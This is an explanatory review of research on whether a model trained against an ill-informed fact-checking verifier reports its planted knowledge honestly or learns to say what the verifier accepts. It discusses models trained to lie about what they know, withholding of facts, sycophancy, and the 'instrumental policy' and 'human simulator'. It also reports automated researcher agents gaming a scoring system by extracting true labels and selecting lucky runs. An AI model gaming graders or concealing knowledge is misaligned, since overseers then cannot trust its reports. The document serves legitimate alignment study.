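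Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a similar problem in seven families of models that other researchers had trained to lie. There was limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting. For their own models, they tested for the belief with tasks that never mention it. They trained one model to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate a first-person sentence into French, where the grammar forces a choice of gender, the model used the feminine forms. For the Tarn Bridge, the experimenter could ask how long the bridge had been open in 1950. A policy that has learned the planted date should answer 20 years.

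### Side effects of planting

Training a model on invented facts can make it worse at telling other invented things from real ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, call this *reality drift*. They measured how likely a model was to call various people, companies and substances real, and subtracted the average for made-up names from the average for real ones. For Qwen3-14B, the difference fell from 87.4 percentage points to 31.4 after training on synthetic documents. The trained model gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. A policy with reality drift might invent more names, lose more reward and become cautious for reasons unrelated to the planted facts.

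Nutter and colleagues reduced the drift with a method they call *grafting*. They trained the base model, the version that exists before a developer turns it into an assistant, on the documents, then added the resulting change in parameters to the finished assistant. With grafting, the difference between real and made-up names was 69.7 points. In a separate test with five false facts, grafting planted the facts slightly less firmly (82 against 93 on a 100-point scale) but avoided 73% of the drift on made-up names.

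The model may also fail to use a planted fact. Højmark and Scheurer found that models could often recall a fact when asked directly but ignored it in tasks where it was relevant. A policy that writes a general account of the Tarn Bridge might therefore omit Mara Quist even before any verifier has scored its answers. Højmark and Scheurer got models to use planted facts more often by leaving out the ordinary web pages and by making the documents resemble the test tasks. Slocum and colleagues had included the web pages to stop models from mentioning planted facts in unrelated answers, so an experimenter has to balance omissions in relevant answers against mentions in unrelated ones.

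Verifier training can also make the policy forget facts. Davidson and colleagues taught 150 invented facts to models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used ten paraphrased sentences for each fact. One fact was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures an imaginary disease. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to state the planted facts collapsed. Their ability to recognize the right answer declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

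This finding complicates an obvious test for concealment. Suppose that after verifier training the policy no longer names Mara Quist but still accepts her name when someone suggests it. The policy might be withholding the name, but ordinary forgetting can produce the same pattern. A useful control is a policy trained for just as long on a reward unrelated to the planted facts. Davidson and colleagues used ordinary training on text, so reinforcement learning could cause a different amount of forgetting.

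### Facts placed in the prompt

Creating a separate set of documents and running separate training for each fact is expensive. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, instead trained one model to accept any fact in a marked slot of its system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Each training document followed a prompt containing the fact it was about. The tests used facts that had not appeared in training. An answer counted toward the "belief rate" only if it acted on the fact and didn't cite the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, Qwen3-8B, 0.65 after training on 100 facts, and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

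The main advantage for a fact-checking experiment is that the experimenter can put Mara Quist, a different name or nothing in the slot, and so test one policy under every condition. The model also kept most of its ability to tell real names from made-up ones. But it abandoned facts more readily when challenged than models trained on documents about each fact. Facts about events after its training data ended are the most similar to the Mara Quist case, and it did worse than the other models on every test of them because it tended to attribute those events to the prompt.

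Sutradhar and Roger then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning its source. The belief rate rose on some tests, but they caution that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning the prompt. The fact-checking experiment has a similar problem, because the verifier's reward changes what the policy states, and those statements are also the experimenter's most direct evidence of what the policy knows.

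### The versions of the policy to compare

The basic experiment compares three versions of the policy, which researchers call *arms*:

- The policy before training has the planted facts and has received no reward from the verifier. It shows how often the policy reports the facts without that pressure.
- The verifier-trained policy has learned from a verifier that lacks the facts.
- The answer-key-trained policy has learned from a grader that has them.

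The two trained versions should differ only in the facts available to the grader. The simplest way to do this is to add the planted documents to the verifier's index for one run and leave them out for the other. The prompts, the reward formula and the number of training steps stay the same. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) compared published methods and found that rewards meant for factuality can credit length, format or brevity instead. One reward gave as much credit to a true but irrelevant claim as to a relevant one. If the reward formulas differed, one version of the policy might learn to write longer answers, which would give it more opportunities to mention Mara Quist.

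Rewarding a policy for naming Mara Quist could also teach it her name if it didn't already know it. The experimenter should therefore use some planted facts in training and hold out others for the final test. The held-out facts can also be used to test whether the verifier-trained policy omits facts that never lowered its reward. Yue and Vance used a similar split for former capitals.

The experimenter also needs to measure the starting score on a new attempt after selecting the facts. If the experimenter keeps only the facts that the policy stated correctly on one attempt, some of those answers will have been lucky, so the score would fall on a second attempt even without any training.

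Answer-key training also works best with facts that the policy believes. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested this by training a model to admit whether its previous answer was true. The questions were so hard that the model always got them wrong, usually with the same wrong answer. Training on admissions that were true but contradicted the model's apparent belief removed most of the honesty that the method normally produced in other situations. Much of that honesty returned when the admissions matched the belief instead of the truth. An answer key full of facts that the policy never absorbed could therefore teach it to say what the grader rewards.

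Even a well-built policy trained with an answer key is not a perfect standard of honesty. Friedl and colleagues point out that an agent rewarded for true answers in training may still behave dishonestly in other situations. The policy's score is better understood as the rate at which it reports planted facts when it is rewarded for doing so.

### Why conflicting facts tell more than silent ones

If the verifier-trained policy stops naming Mara Quist, it may be conforming, but it may also have become briefer or partly forgotten her. The omission looks the same in each case, and there is little else to observe for a silent fact.

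The opening year is more informative. Suppose the policy learned 1930, the verifier's page lists 1935, and the policy answers 1935 after training. A cautious policy would leave the year out, and random error wouldn't shift the answers to 1935 in particular. For each conflicting fact, the experimenter can count how often the policy gives the planted answer, the verifier's answer, another answer or none. A rise in the verifier's answer on facts kept out of training is the clearest behavioral sign of conformity, although the policy may also have changed its belief.

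This comparison works only if the policy can tell what the verifier's documents contain. If the policy has never seen 1935 given as the opening year, it can match the verifier's answer only by chance. The planted documents could therefore mention both dates, for example by stating that encyclopedias give 1935 but county records show an opening in 1930.

The explicit correction also guards against a problem Davidson and colleagues found. They taught models one answer to a question and then trained them on sentences with a different answer. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but accepted both answers when asked to check each one. Davidson and colleagues call this a *multi-verse* state and attribute it to the new sentences not marking the old answer as wrong. If a policy accepts both 1930 and 1935, neither answer is clearly dishonest. Before training, the experimenter should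 ask about each year separately and keep only the facts for which the policy accepts the planted answer and rejects the verifier's.

Conflicting facts from an old index need the same check. Davidson and colleagues used the weekly Billboard song chart and found traces of the multi-verse state in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3. For a given chart position, the models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position in a neighboring week than a random song from the top ten.

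To imitate a supervisor who knows less than the model, the experimenter should also give the policy better information than the verifier. One option is to train the policy on real, current facts and give the verifier an outdated index. Another is to invent the whole subject and stipulate that the policy's documents are accurate. Many of the false facts planted by Slocum and colleagues are convenient to use because they would conflict with an ordinary web search. But the verifier is right about these facts, so a policy that stops asserting them has been usefully corrected.

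### A flaw in the usual score

The performance gap recovered (PGR) can be misleading here because the experiment is designed so that the weak supervisor, the verifier, scores about zero on planted facts.

Suppose the policy correctly states 80% of the planted facts before training, 55% after verifier training and 92% after answer-key training. Then:

PGR = (55 − 0) / (92 − 0) ≈ 0.60

Training made the policy less forthcoming by 25 percentage points, even though a result of 0.60 would usually be read as the verifier's weak supervision closing 60% of the gap. By the same formula, the untrained policy would have scored 80/92, or 0.87. The formula doesn't include the starting score, so the result would also be 0.60 if the policy had started at 20% and training had nearly tripled its score.

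The result also depends on the question format. If every question had two options, a verifier with no information would get half right by guessing, and the same policy scores would give (55 − 50) / (92 − 50), or about 0.12.

One alternative is to measure progress from the policy's own starting point. This gives (55 − 80) / (92 − 80), or about −2.1, which has the right sign. But the measure is unstable when answer-key training adds little. If the answer-key-trained policy had reached only 82%, the same loss would give −12.5. It is safer to report the three scores, along with what replaced the missing answers. The invented figures below show why, using two policies that both fall to 55% on conflicting facts.

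| Answer given (%) | Before training | Policy A after training | Policy B after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted answer | 80 | 55 | 55 |
| No answer | 10 | 38 | 11 |
| Verifier's answer | 4 | 3 | 30 |
| Another answer | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Both policies have a PGR of 0.60. Policy A has mostly become reticent, while Policy B has taken up the verifier's version.

The number of facts limits how precisely an experiment can measure such differences. With 24 independent facts, a score of 55% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and with 150 the standard error is about 4 points. Asking about the same fact many times helps much less than adding new facts, because a policy's answers about one fact tend to agree.

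### Whether anyone has run the full experiment

No published study appears to have combined planted facts, a reward from a claim verifier that lacks those facts, and a comparison with answer-key training. Yue and Vance came close, but they used neither planted facts nor a check against documents.

Bottman and Oblomkov withheld a way of checking answers from the reward, rather than a fact. In one of their tasks, a model had to decide whether a short program was correct or had a bug. They had tests that would have exposed every bug, but the reward gave credit for the verdict "correct" without running them. They could use the tests to count exactly how often the model approved a faulty program. However, their models had to find the bugs by reasoning, so a wrong verdict could reflect either a lack of skill or dishonesty.

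Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, created a gap between what a model knows and what its overseer can check. In one of five test settings, they trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing of them. An overseer who can't read the cipher can't tell that the denial is false, but the model could not follow the instructions without understanding them. The researchers then tried to make the models more honest without labeled examples from these settings. Training on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%, and prompts that encouraged honesty brought it to 65%. The study tested ways to restore honesty in models that already lie, and it did not use rewards from an ill-informed verifier.

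*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) trained models without access to the truth by using *peer prediction*, which scores an answer by how much it helps predict other participants' answers. Training on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers made deceptive models more accurate. A planted-fact experiment could add this method as another arm, although peers that have no information about Mara Quist may be no better able than the verifier to reward her name.

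Much of what the full experiment needs already exists. Luo and colleagues, for instance, have trained the same models under both a strict and a lenient reward. Planting facts in those models before training would make each run a verifier-trained arm. Repeating the run with the planted documents in the index would produce the answer-key-trained arm.

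## The case that a weak verifier can bring out honest answers

Until someone runs the full experiment, the case for expecting honest answers rests on an argument about how models learn and on results from related experiments. The argument assumes that the policy already represents which claims are true, so the verifier only has to draw this knowledge out, and that "report what you know" is the easiest rule that fits all the checkable facts. To treat facts the verifier lacks differently, the policy would need some way to recognize them, and it may never learn one.

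### Why reporting might be the easiest rule

Burns and colleagues illustrate the first premise with programming. A model that can write complicated code should also know whether the code follows the user's instructions. Its supervisor then only has to indicate which question the model should answer, and can make some mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that models contain such knowledge. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, using five kinds of true and false statements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, which suggests that the model represents truth in a similar way across them. Slocum and colleagues' probes classified most planted facts as true, so the premise may well hold for Mara Quist too.

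But the probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear and are the falsehoods most similar to conformity. Probes trained on all the kinds of data did detect them, so the information was present in a less obvious form. Probes also transferred better between ordinary truth and sycophancy in base models than in chat models, which suggests that assistant training had separated the two. Training against a verifier might also separate them.

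EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, interprets the second premise in terms of probability. Weak labels include the supervisor's mistakes, so they are better evidence for the supervisor's habits than for the truth. But a large pretrained model starts with a strong leaning toward the truth, and limited training may not overcome it.

The optimists' argument holds only if the policy and the verifier rarely disagree about training facts, or if training is short. Suppose the policy's initial odds favor honest reporting over conformity by 1,000 to 1, and each disagreement shifts them toward conformity by a factor of 2, while agreements change nothing. After ten disagreements the odds are about even, and after twenty they are about 1,000 to 1 for conformity. These numbers are invented, and real training doesn't calculate odds like this.

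### Christiano's grid

Paul Christiano's *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* (2021) proposed a test with no disagreements. In his example, a model has learned to predict English and French text but has seen few translations. Its trainers want it to answer questions in English about French sentences. They can check answers about grammar in a textbook and definitions in a dictionary, but they cannot check answers about tone.

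| | Grammar | Definitions | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the knowledge to predict text | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives plausible answers | Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Gives accurate answers | Trained | Trained | **?** |

The trainers fill in every cell but the last, and then bilingual speakers grade the model's answers about tone. The model already uses tone to predict the next word, so a poor result would mean that its habit of reporting what it knows had not carried over to the new category, rather than simply that it lacked the knowledge.

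Christiano guessed that training for accuracy in two categories would not be enough, so he added the middle row. People who can't judge the tone of a French sentence still know what an answer about tone looks like. If they ask whether the author is angry or sad and the model defines a word, they can tell that it hasn't answered the question. If the model says that a particular word suggests sadness, they can tell that this is the right sort of answer, even if they don't know whether it is true.

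A model rewarded for plausible answers about tone could either tell the truth or fabricate convincingly. To fabricate, it would have to answer accurately in two categories and make up answers in the third, while an honest model could follow the same rule in all three. Trainers can make fabrication harder by checking for consistency, for instance by asking about the same phrase in several contexts.

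Christiano deliberately used only a few categories. Models usually generalize better from a thousand varied examples, but he expected the real problem to involve a few large jumps, such as from questions people can answer with careful thought to questions nobody can answer. He also recommended comparing a model trained on all the categories with one trained with a category held out, because categories differ in difficulty. The policy trained with the answer key serves the same purpose in a fact-checking experiment.

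He put the chance of a strong positive result on the translation task at "maybe ~50%". He thought such a result should eventually make pessimists less worried, although he still expected smarter systems to develop an "instrumental policy" of telling people what they want to hear. A model that fabricated convincingly would seriously challenge the most optimistic views.

How well the grid describes a fact-checker depends on the reward rule. Facts that the verifier has correspond to grammar and definitions. Silent facts under the lenient rule are the closest match to tone, because Mara Quist's name and an invented one both pass. But an answer that leaves the name out also passes, whereas Christiano's trainers could mark down an answer that avoided the question. The match fails under the strict rule, where the trainers would be penalizing every statement about tone. Christiano's estimate does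 not cover that case or the case of conflicting facts, where the trainers would be rewarding the errors in a faulty guide to tone.

In a simpler experiment, *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) trained models on truthful answers to some categories of TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. The models also became more truthful in the categories left out of training, and did nearly as well there as a model trained on every category. Truthfulness can therefore spread from one topic to another. But the models received no reward for answers in the left-out categories, so nothing in the training discouraged true answers there.

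### What weak labels brought out

The supervisors used by Burns and colleagues did make mistakes, and the students learned from them. The experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest. There were three types of task:

- **Language:** yes-or-no questions from 22 datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment.
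- **Chess:** finding the best first move in a puzzle.
- **Reward modeling:** predicting which of two ChatGPT replies a person preferred.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) was highest on language tasks, where it was above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors and often above 0.5 for the largest students. In chess it was near zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. In reward modeling it was usually about 0.1. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less in chess.

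A change to the training target raised the language scores considerably. Normally the student learns to match the supervisor's probability that an answer is right. The *confidence loss* mixes in the student's own opinion, rounded to 0 or 1:

target = (1 − α) · supervisor's probability + α · student's rounded opinion

The confidence loss helps a student overrule a hesitant supervisor more than a confident one. Suppose the claim is that the Tarn Bridge opened in 1930. The supervisor gives it a probability of 0.2, and the student gives it 0.95, which rounds to 1. If α is 0.5, the target rises from 0.2 to 0.6, and the student learns that the claim is probably true. If the supervisor is certain that the claim is false, as a fact-checker might be if it had a page that gives the year as 1935, the target is only 0.5.

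With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method increased the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It was slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. EleutherAI later tested both methods with a supervisor of half a billion parameters and a student of 8 billion. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement. The confidence loss beat ordinary training on 16 of them, but the average gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.135).

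The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that a student's rate of agreement with its supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so the student must have agreed with some wrong labels. When the gap between the models was large, copying increased during training. Stopping when the student did best on the true labels would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on language tasks and 5 on reward modeling, but a real supervisor wouldn't have those labels. With unlimited data, ordinary training should lead the student to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which would reduce PGR to zero.

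Two findings support the optimistic view. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them, and the confidence loss reduced copying further. Training on weak labels also made correct answers easier to recover from the student's internal activations. A linear probe fitted with true labels scored 72% on average before the student had any weak supervision and 78% afterwards, compared with 82% for full training on true labels. The probe was also clearly more accurate than the weakly supervised student's own answers, so a model can give worse answers than its internal knowledge allows.

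These averages combine questions the supervisors got right with questions they got wrong, and the supervisors' errors came from a lack of ability rather than missing documents. The students also had to choose an answer to each question, so they could not leave a fact out, which is what a strict fact-checker encourages.

### Deciding when to use the weak label

If some weak labels do harm, an obvious remedy is to ignore them on questions the student can already answer. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a classifier to estimate the probability that the student can answer a question correctly. When the estimate is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. The table gives accuracy with GPT-2 as the supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model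 as the student.

| | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor (%) | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student, all weak labels (%) | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Student, selected labels (%) | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Student, true labels (%) | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |
| PGR, all weak labels | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| PGR, selected labels | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

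In the same comparison, the confidence loss had a PGR of −0.11 on BoolQ, meaning the student did worse than its supervisor. With a better supervisor, a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, selection achieved PGRs of 0.71, 0.41 and 0.45 on the three sets.

In the Tarn Bridge example, this method could protect a fact that conflicts with the verifier's answer. A policy that was confident the year was 1930 would train on its own answer, and the verifier's answer of 1935 would have no effect. The method would equally protect an honest mistake, such as an answer of 1931 that a policy had learned from a misprint.

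The classifier must also recognize what the student knows on topics without labels. Lang and colleagues trained it on science exam questions with known answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.89 at identifying which SciQ questions the student could answer, close to the 0.92 of a classifier trained on SciQ itself. On school mathematics it scored 0.48, no better than chance, and nobody has tested it on planted facts.

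Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, judge the supervisor instead of the student. A small network reads the supervisor's internal activations and estimates whether its answer is correct. They trained this network on questions from MMLU with known answers, then applied it to five other sets of multiple-choice questions about world knowledge. The student trained only on the weak labels with the highest estimates, about 98% of which were correct. These are the average accuracies for the largest student in each of two model families:

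| | OLMo2 (1B supervisor, 13B student) | Qwen3 (0.6B supervisor, 14B student) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (%) | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Student before training (%) | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Student, random weak labels (%) | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Student, most trusted weak labels (%) | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Student, true labels (%) | 81.2 | 87.0 |

Trusted weak labels did as well as true labels in five of eight model pairs, significantly better in one and significantly worse in two.

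Uzunoğlu and colleagues measured improvement relative to the student's performance before training. For the OLMo2 student, training on random weak labels produced 12% of the possible improvement, and training on trusted labels produced 96%. The corresponding values for performance gap recovered (PGR) would have been 0.83 and 0.99, compared with 0.81 before training.

A similar filter could reduce a fact-checker's influence on facts it judges badly, but it would probably miss the most important cases. When the verifier correctly reads 1935 from an encyclopedia page that is wrong or incomplete, it has made no mistake that its activations could reveal, so a trust function trained to detect errors of ability would have nothing to detect. Discarding a label also doesn't determine what the student will say about that fact. Uzunoğlu and colleagues didn't separately score the questions the supervisor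 had answered wrongly.

### How automated researchers raised the score to 0.97

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI search for better methods. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, using a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter student. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their results. They reached a PGR of 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

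One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relied heavily on the first premise of the optimists' argument, using the weak supervisor mostly to point the student toward a distinction it could already make. The method searched the student's activations, without using any labels, for a direction that separated better replies from worse ones. This search couldn't show which end of the direction meant "better", so the method chose the end that agreed with most of the weak labels. It then gave more weight to training examples on which the direction and the weak label agreed. Further training rewarded the student for being confident and for giving the same verdict whichever reply came first.

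Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on new tasks, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 for judging mathematical answers and 0.47 for judging computer code. A second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. This second method relied on the student's untrained judgments, which were much weaker for code.

Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiments and tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. The method estimates how reliable each weak label is and combines the label with the student model's own preference. On data about the helpfulness of chat replies, it improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within noise. The model's preferences, as measured, were too weak to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of questioning the model would have helped, since they had asked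 it only for a one-letter choice. The trial shows that a method for drawing out a model's knowledge fails if it can't first measure that knowledge clearly.

The answer key also contributed more to the result than a PGR of 0.97 suggests. The agents never had the true labels in their workspace, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a PGR for each attempt. Some exploited this by changing single predictions to discover the true labels, or by repeatedly selecting lucky runs. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries. Even the agents that didn't cheat used the scores to guide their search, and computing those scores requires an answer key. An experimenter could use planted facts to search for a better fact-checking reward in the same way, but would then need new planted facts for the final test.

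### Training aimed at honesty

All these experiments measured accuracy. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Honesty Alignment via Learning-to-Rank Supervision*, who are not the team that developed FARCA, made honesty the target. For them, an honest model answers correctly when it knows the answer and admits uncertainty when it doesn't. They ranked answers as follows:

| Answer | Value |
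|---|---|
| Correct | 3 |
| Admits uncertainty, and the model doesn't know | 2 |
| Admits uncertainty, but the model does know | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 |

A model counts as knowing an answer if more than 10% of its sampled responses are correct. The weak supervisor is a small network that uses the model's activations to rank its candidate answers. Xie, Zou and colleagues trained this network on 2,000 labeled questions per dataset, used it to choose answers to the remaining questions, and trained the full model on those choices.

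The honesty score is the average of two rates: how often the model admits uncertainty on questions it can't answer, and how often it doesn't on questions it can. Across three models and three datasets, the main version of the method raised this score by 3.4 to 6.5 points over ordinary training on the 2,000 labeled questions. On PopQA, a Llama model admitted uncertainty on 60% of the questions it didn't know, up from 48%, and on 15% of the questions it did know, up from 13%. A Gemma model improved on both rates, admitting uncertainty on 11% of the questions it knew, down from 20%.

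So a small supervisor can teach a larger model to be more open about what it doesn't know. But this supervisor could read the model's activations, and its training labels came from correct answers. It was weak because it was small and had few examples, not because it lacked any group of facts. The ranking also depends on the answer key. A grader without the key could rate "I don't know" above a true answer, as it could with the reward used by Wei and colleagues.

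In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested whether honest behavior spreads much further. They wrote realistic conversations in twelve domains to train fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and care about risks. These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data. A comparison model received the same amount of training without them.

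The trained model did better on 44 of 53 tests that were not part of its training, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. One of the tests it improved on was MASK, which compares a model's statements with its beliefs. In a more demanding version of the experiment, the extra conversations were all about health, and the resulting model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating on programming tasks and of deception in the model's written reasoning.

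Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a model on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness. It did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the content of the reward mattered and not just the choice of conversations. In the model trained for honesty, refusals rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. The added refusals do not explain the whole gain, because this model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when only cases in which neither model refused were compared.

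This is the best evidence so far that a reward can teach honesty as a general habit. The experiment resembles Christiano's grid, with health as the trained category and other subjects as the new ones. But the graders applied criteria written for each conversation, and the experiment included no facts that the model knew and the graders didn't. It therefore tested whether honesty carries over from health to subjects such as programming, but not whether it carries over from facts a grader can check to facts it can't.

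Some of the criteria would even discourage a policy from stating a silent fact. In one example, a user asks about a doubtful study of a Crohn's disease treatment and wants only claims that can be defended in public. The criteria reward the model for withdrawing the unverifiable claim and offering only claims that are "checkable and defensible". This is appropriate for that user, but a policy that did the same everywhere would not mention Mara Quist.

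Habits learned in training can also spread in ways that make a model less honest. Jagadeesh and colleagues started from earlier findings that training a model to misbehave in one narrow way, such as writing insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. If training with a strict verifier leads a policy to withhold some of what it knows, that habit could spread too, as it did to new questions about former capitals in Yue and Vance's experiment.

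## The case that the policy learns what the verifier accepts

The optimists base their argument on which rule is easiest to learn, while the pessimists base theirs on which rule gets the most reward. The reward doesn't depend on what the policy believes, so a policy that predicted the verifier's verdict on each possible answer, and gave the answer most likely to be accepted, would get at least as much reward as a policy that reported its beliefs. It could get more wherever the verifier is wrong.

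### Why predicting the verdict pays

Let r(x, a) be the verifier's reward for answer a to question x, h(x) the honest answer, and s(x) the answer with the highest expected reward. Then for every question:

expected r(x, s(x)) ≥ expected r(x, h(x))

This is true by definition, because the honest answer is one of the candidates for s(x). Suppose an encyclopedia is wrong about 2% of the training questions, the policy knows the right answer to all of them, and each accepted answer earns one point. The honest policy averages 0.98 and a perfect predictor averages 1. The gap is small, but the policy can close it only by learning about the encyclopedia, not by learning more about bridges. A predictor gains nothing from verifier errors it can't foresee.

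Christiano named the two policies in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), which considers a model trained on questions that people can answer with confidence. The *intended policy* answers honestly, to the best of the model's ability. The *instrumental policy* gives the answer it predicts a human would give. Christiano worried that a model could naturally learn either one.

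A comment on the same post gives two reasons why training might favor the instrumental policy. First, if the training answers contain predictable errors, a model that predicts those answers will reproduce the errors, while an honest model will lose points. Second, most correct answers can be worded in many ways, so a model that has to match a human's wording must learn a good deal about how that human thinks. The second reason applies less to a fact-checker, which in principle accepts any wording of a supported claim.

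*A problem and three ideas* points out that an honest policy and one that reports what the verifier accepts share almost all of their computation, because both have to work out the facts before they answer. For the Tarn Bridge, both recall the bridge, its two opening dates and the source of each date. They differ only in the last step, when one gives 1930 and the other 1935. Neither last step is obviously simpler, though optimists hope that honest reporting is the simpler rule.

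As a remedy, Christiano proposed penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than another. If the judge never erred in those clear cases, an honest policy would never lose reward, and the predictor's advantage would disappear. This remedy fails when facts conflict, because if an encyclopedia page gives 1935, rejecting 1930 looks like a clear case.

In *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, Christiano did not expect the instrumental policy to appear in models like GPT-3, which he thought would fail for more mundane reasons. He did expect simple forms of it to appear well before *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training as part of a longer plan. A model can learn to say what its grader will accept without planning anything. Models have improved greatly since 2021, so what he expected of GPT-3 applies to few of the policies that people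 would train today.

### The human simulator and the direct translator

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, published a report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting a model to tell people what it knows. In the report's thought experiment, a camera monitors a diamond in a vault. One part of an AI system predicts what the camera will show. Another part, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer.

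Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The *direct translator* reports what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. The *human simulator* reports what a person watching the camera would conclude. If a thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the lens, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator that it is safe.

More careful labeling does not remove the problem. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a trainer whose list of answers contains no mistakes. Telling the truth and saying whatever the questioner believes would both score perfectly, so training would not favor either one.

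In the fact-checking version, a set of documents replaces the person at the camera. The simulator predicts what someone who had read only those documents would accept.

| Question about the Tarn Bridge | Direct translator | Simulator of the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed it? (both have the fact) | Ada Holm | Ada Holm |
| When did it open? (conflicting fact) | 1930 | 1935 |
| Who was the first toll-keeper? (silent fact) | Mara Quist | No name, or any name, depending on the reward rule |

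The simulator is much easier to test for when the verifier's sources are known. Nobody can list everything a human believes, but if the verifier checks claims against Wikipedia, an experimenter can look up exactly which answers a simulator would have to give. Known sources may also make the simulator easier to learn. The policy has almost certainly trained on Wikipedia, so it can simulate the verifier by recalling that one source, without modeling a human mind.

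### How hard the reward pulls

These arguments give the direction in which the reward pulls, but a policy that is sure of a fact may resist. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model against a *reward model*, a second model that imitates people's ratings. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Under a standard idealization of this training, the new probability of an answer is proportional to:

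old probability × exp(β × reward)

β is the strength of the optimization. If p is the rate of sycophantic answers before training, the change in that rate is proportional to p(1 − p), the same factor as in Bottman and Oblomkov's formula, and to a measure of how much better the reward treats sycophantic answers. So a model that is confident of the facts, whatever the user thinks, hardly changes.

This is a good reply to the pessimists, but it depends on β. To apply the formula to the Tarn Bridge, suppose the policy will answer either 1930, which gets a reward of 0, or 1935, which gets a reward of 1. The table gives the probability that the policy answers 1935 after training.

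| Probability of 1935 before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 89% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 13% | 96% |

Confidence protects a fact under weak optimization but only delays the change under strong optimization. The formula also treats each question separately, so it describes what happens to the opening year if that question comes up in training, but not what happens to facts that never come up.

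Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favoring agreement were common in their experiments and behavior drifted in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward. This would help little with a fact-checker, because it requires knowing which beliefs are false, and a developer who knew which of the verifier's pages were wrong would correct them.

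### Errors where the supervisor is ignorant

In *Super(ficial)-Alignment* (2024), presented at ICLR 2025, Yang, Shen and colleagues looked for signs that strong models behave differently in areas their supervisor doesn't know. Their experiment extends the weak-to-strong setup of Burns and colleagues. The models learned to pick the harmless reply from a pair. The weak model trained on 4,000 correct labels, and the strong model trained on 4,000 labels produced by the weak model.

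The researchers then trained the strong model again with a second, conflicting goal. In the "explicit" version, whenever the model already leaned toward the harmful reply, it earned extra reward for doing so. In the "implicit" version, it also trained on 4,000 examples of people's preferences for helpful replies, since the most helpful reply to a dangerous request is often not the harmless one. With the second goal, the model got some answers wrong that it had gotten right without it. Yang and colleagues call these losses the *conflict tax* and examined where they occurred.

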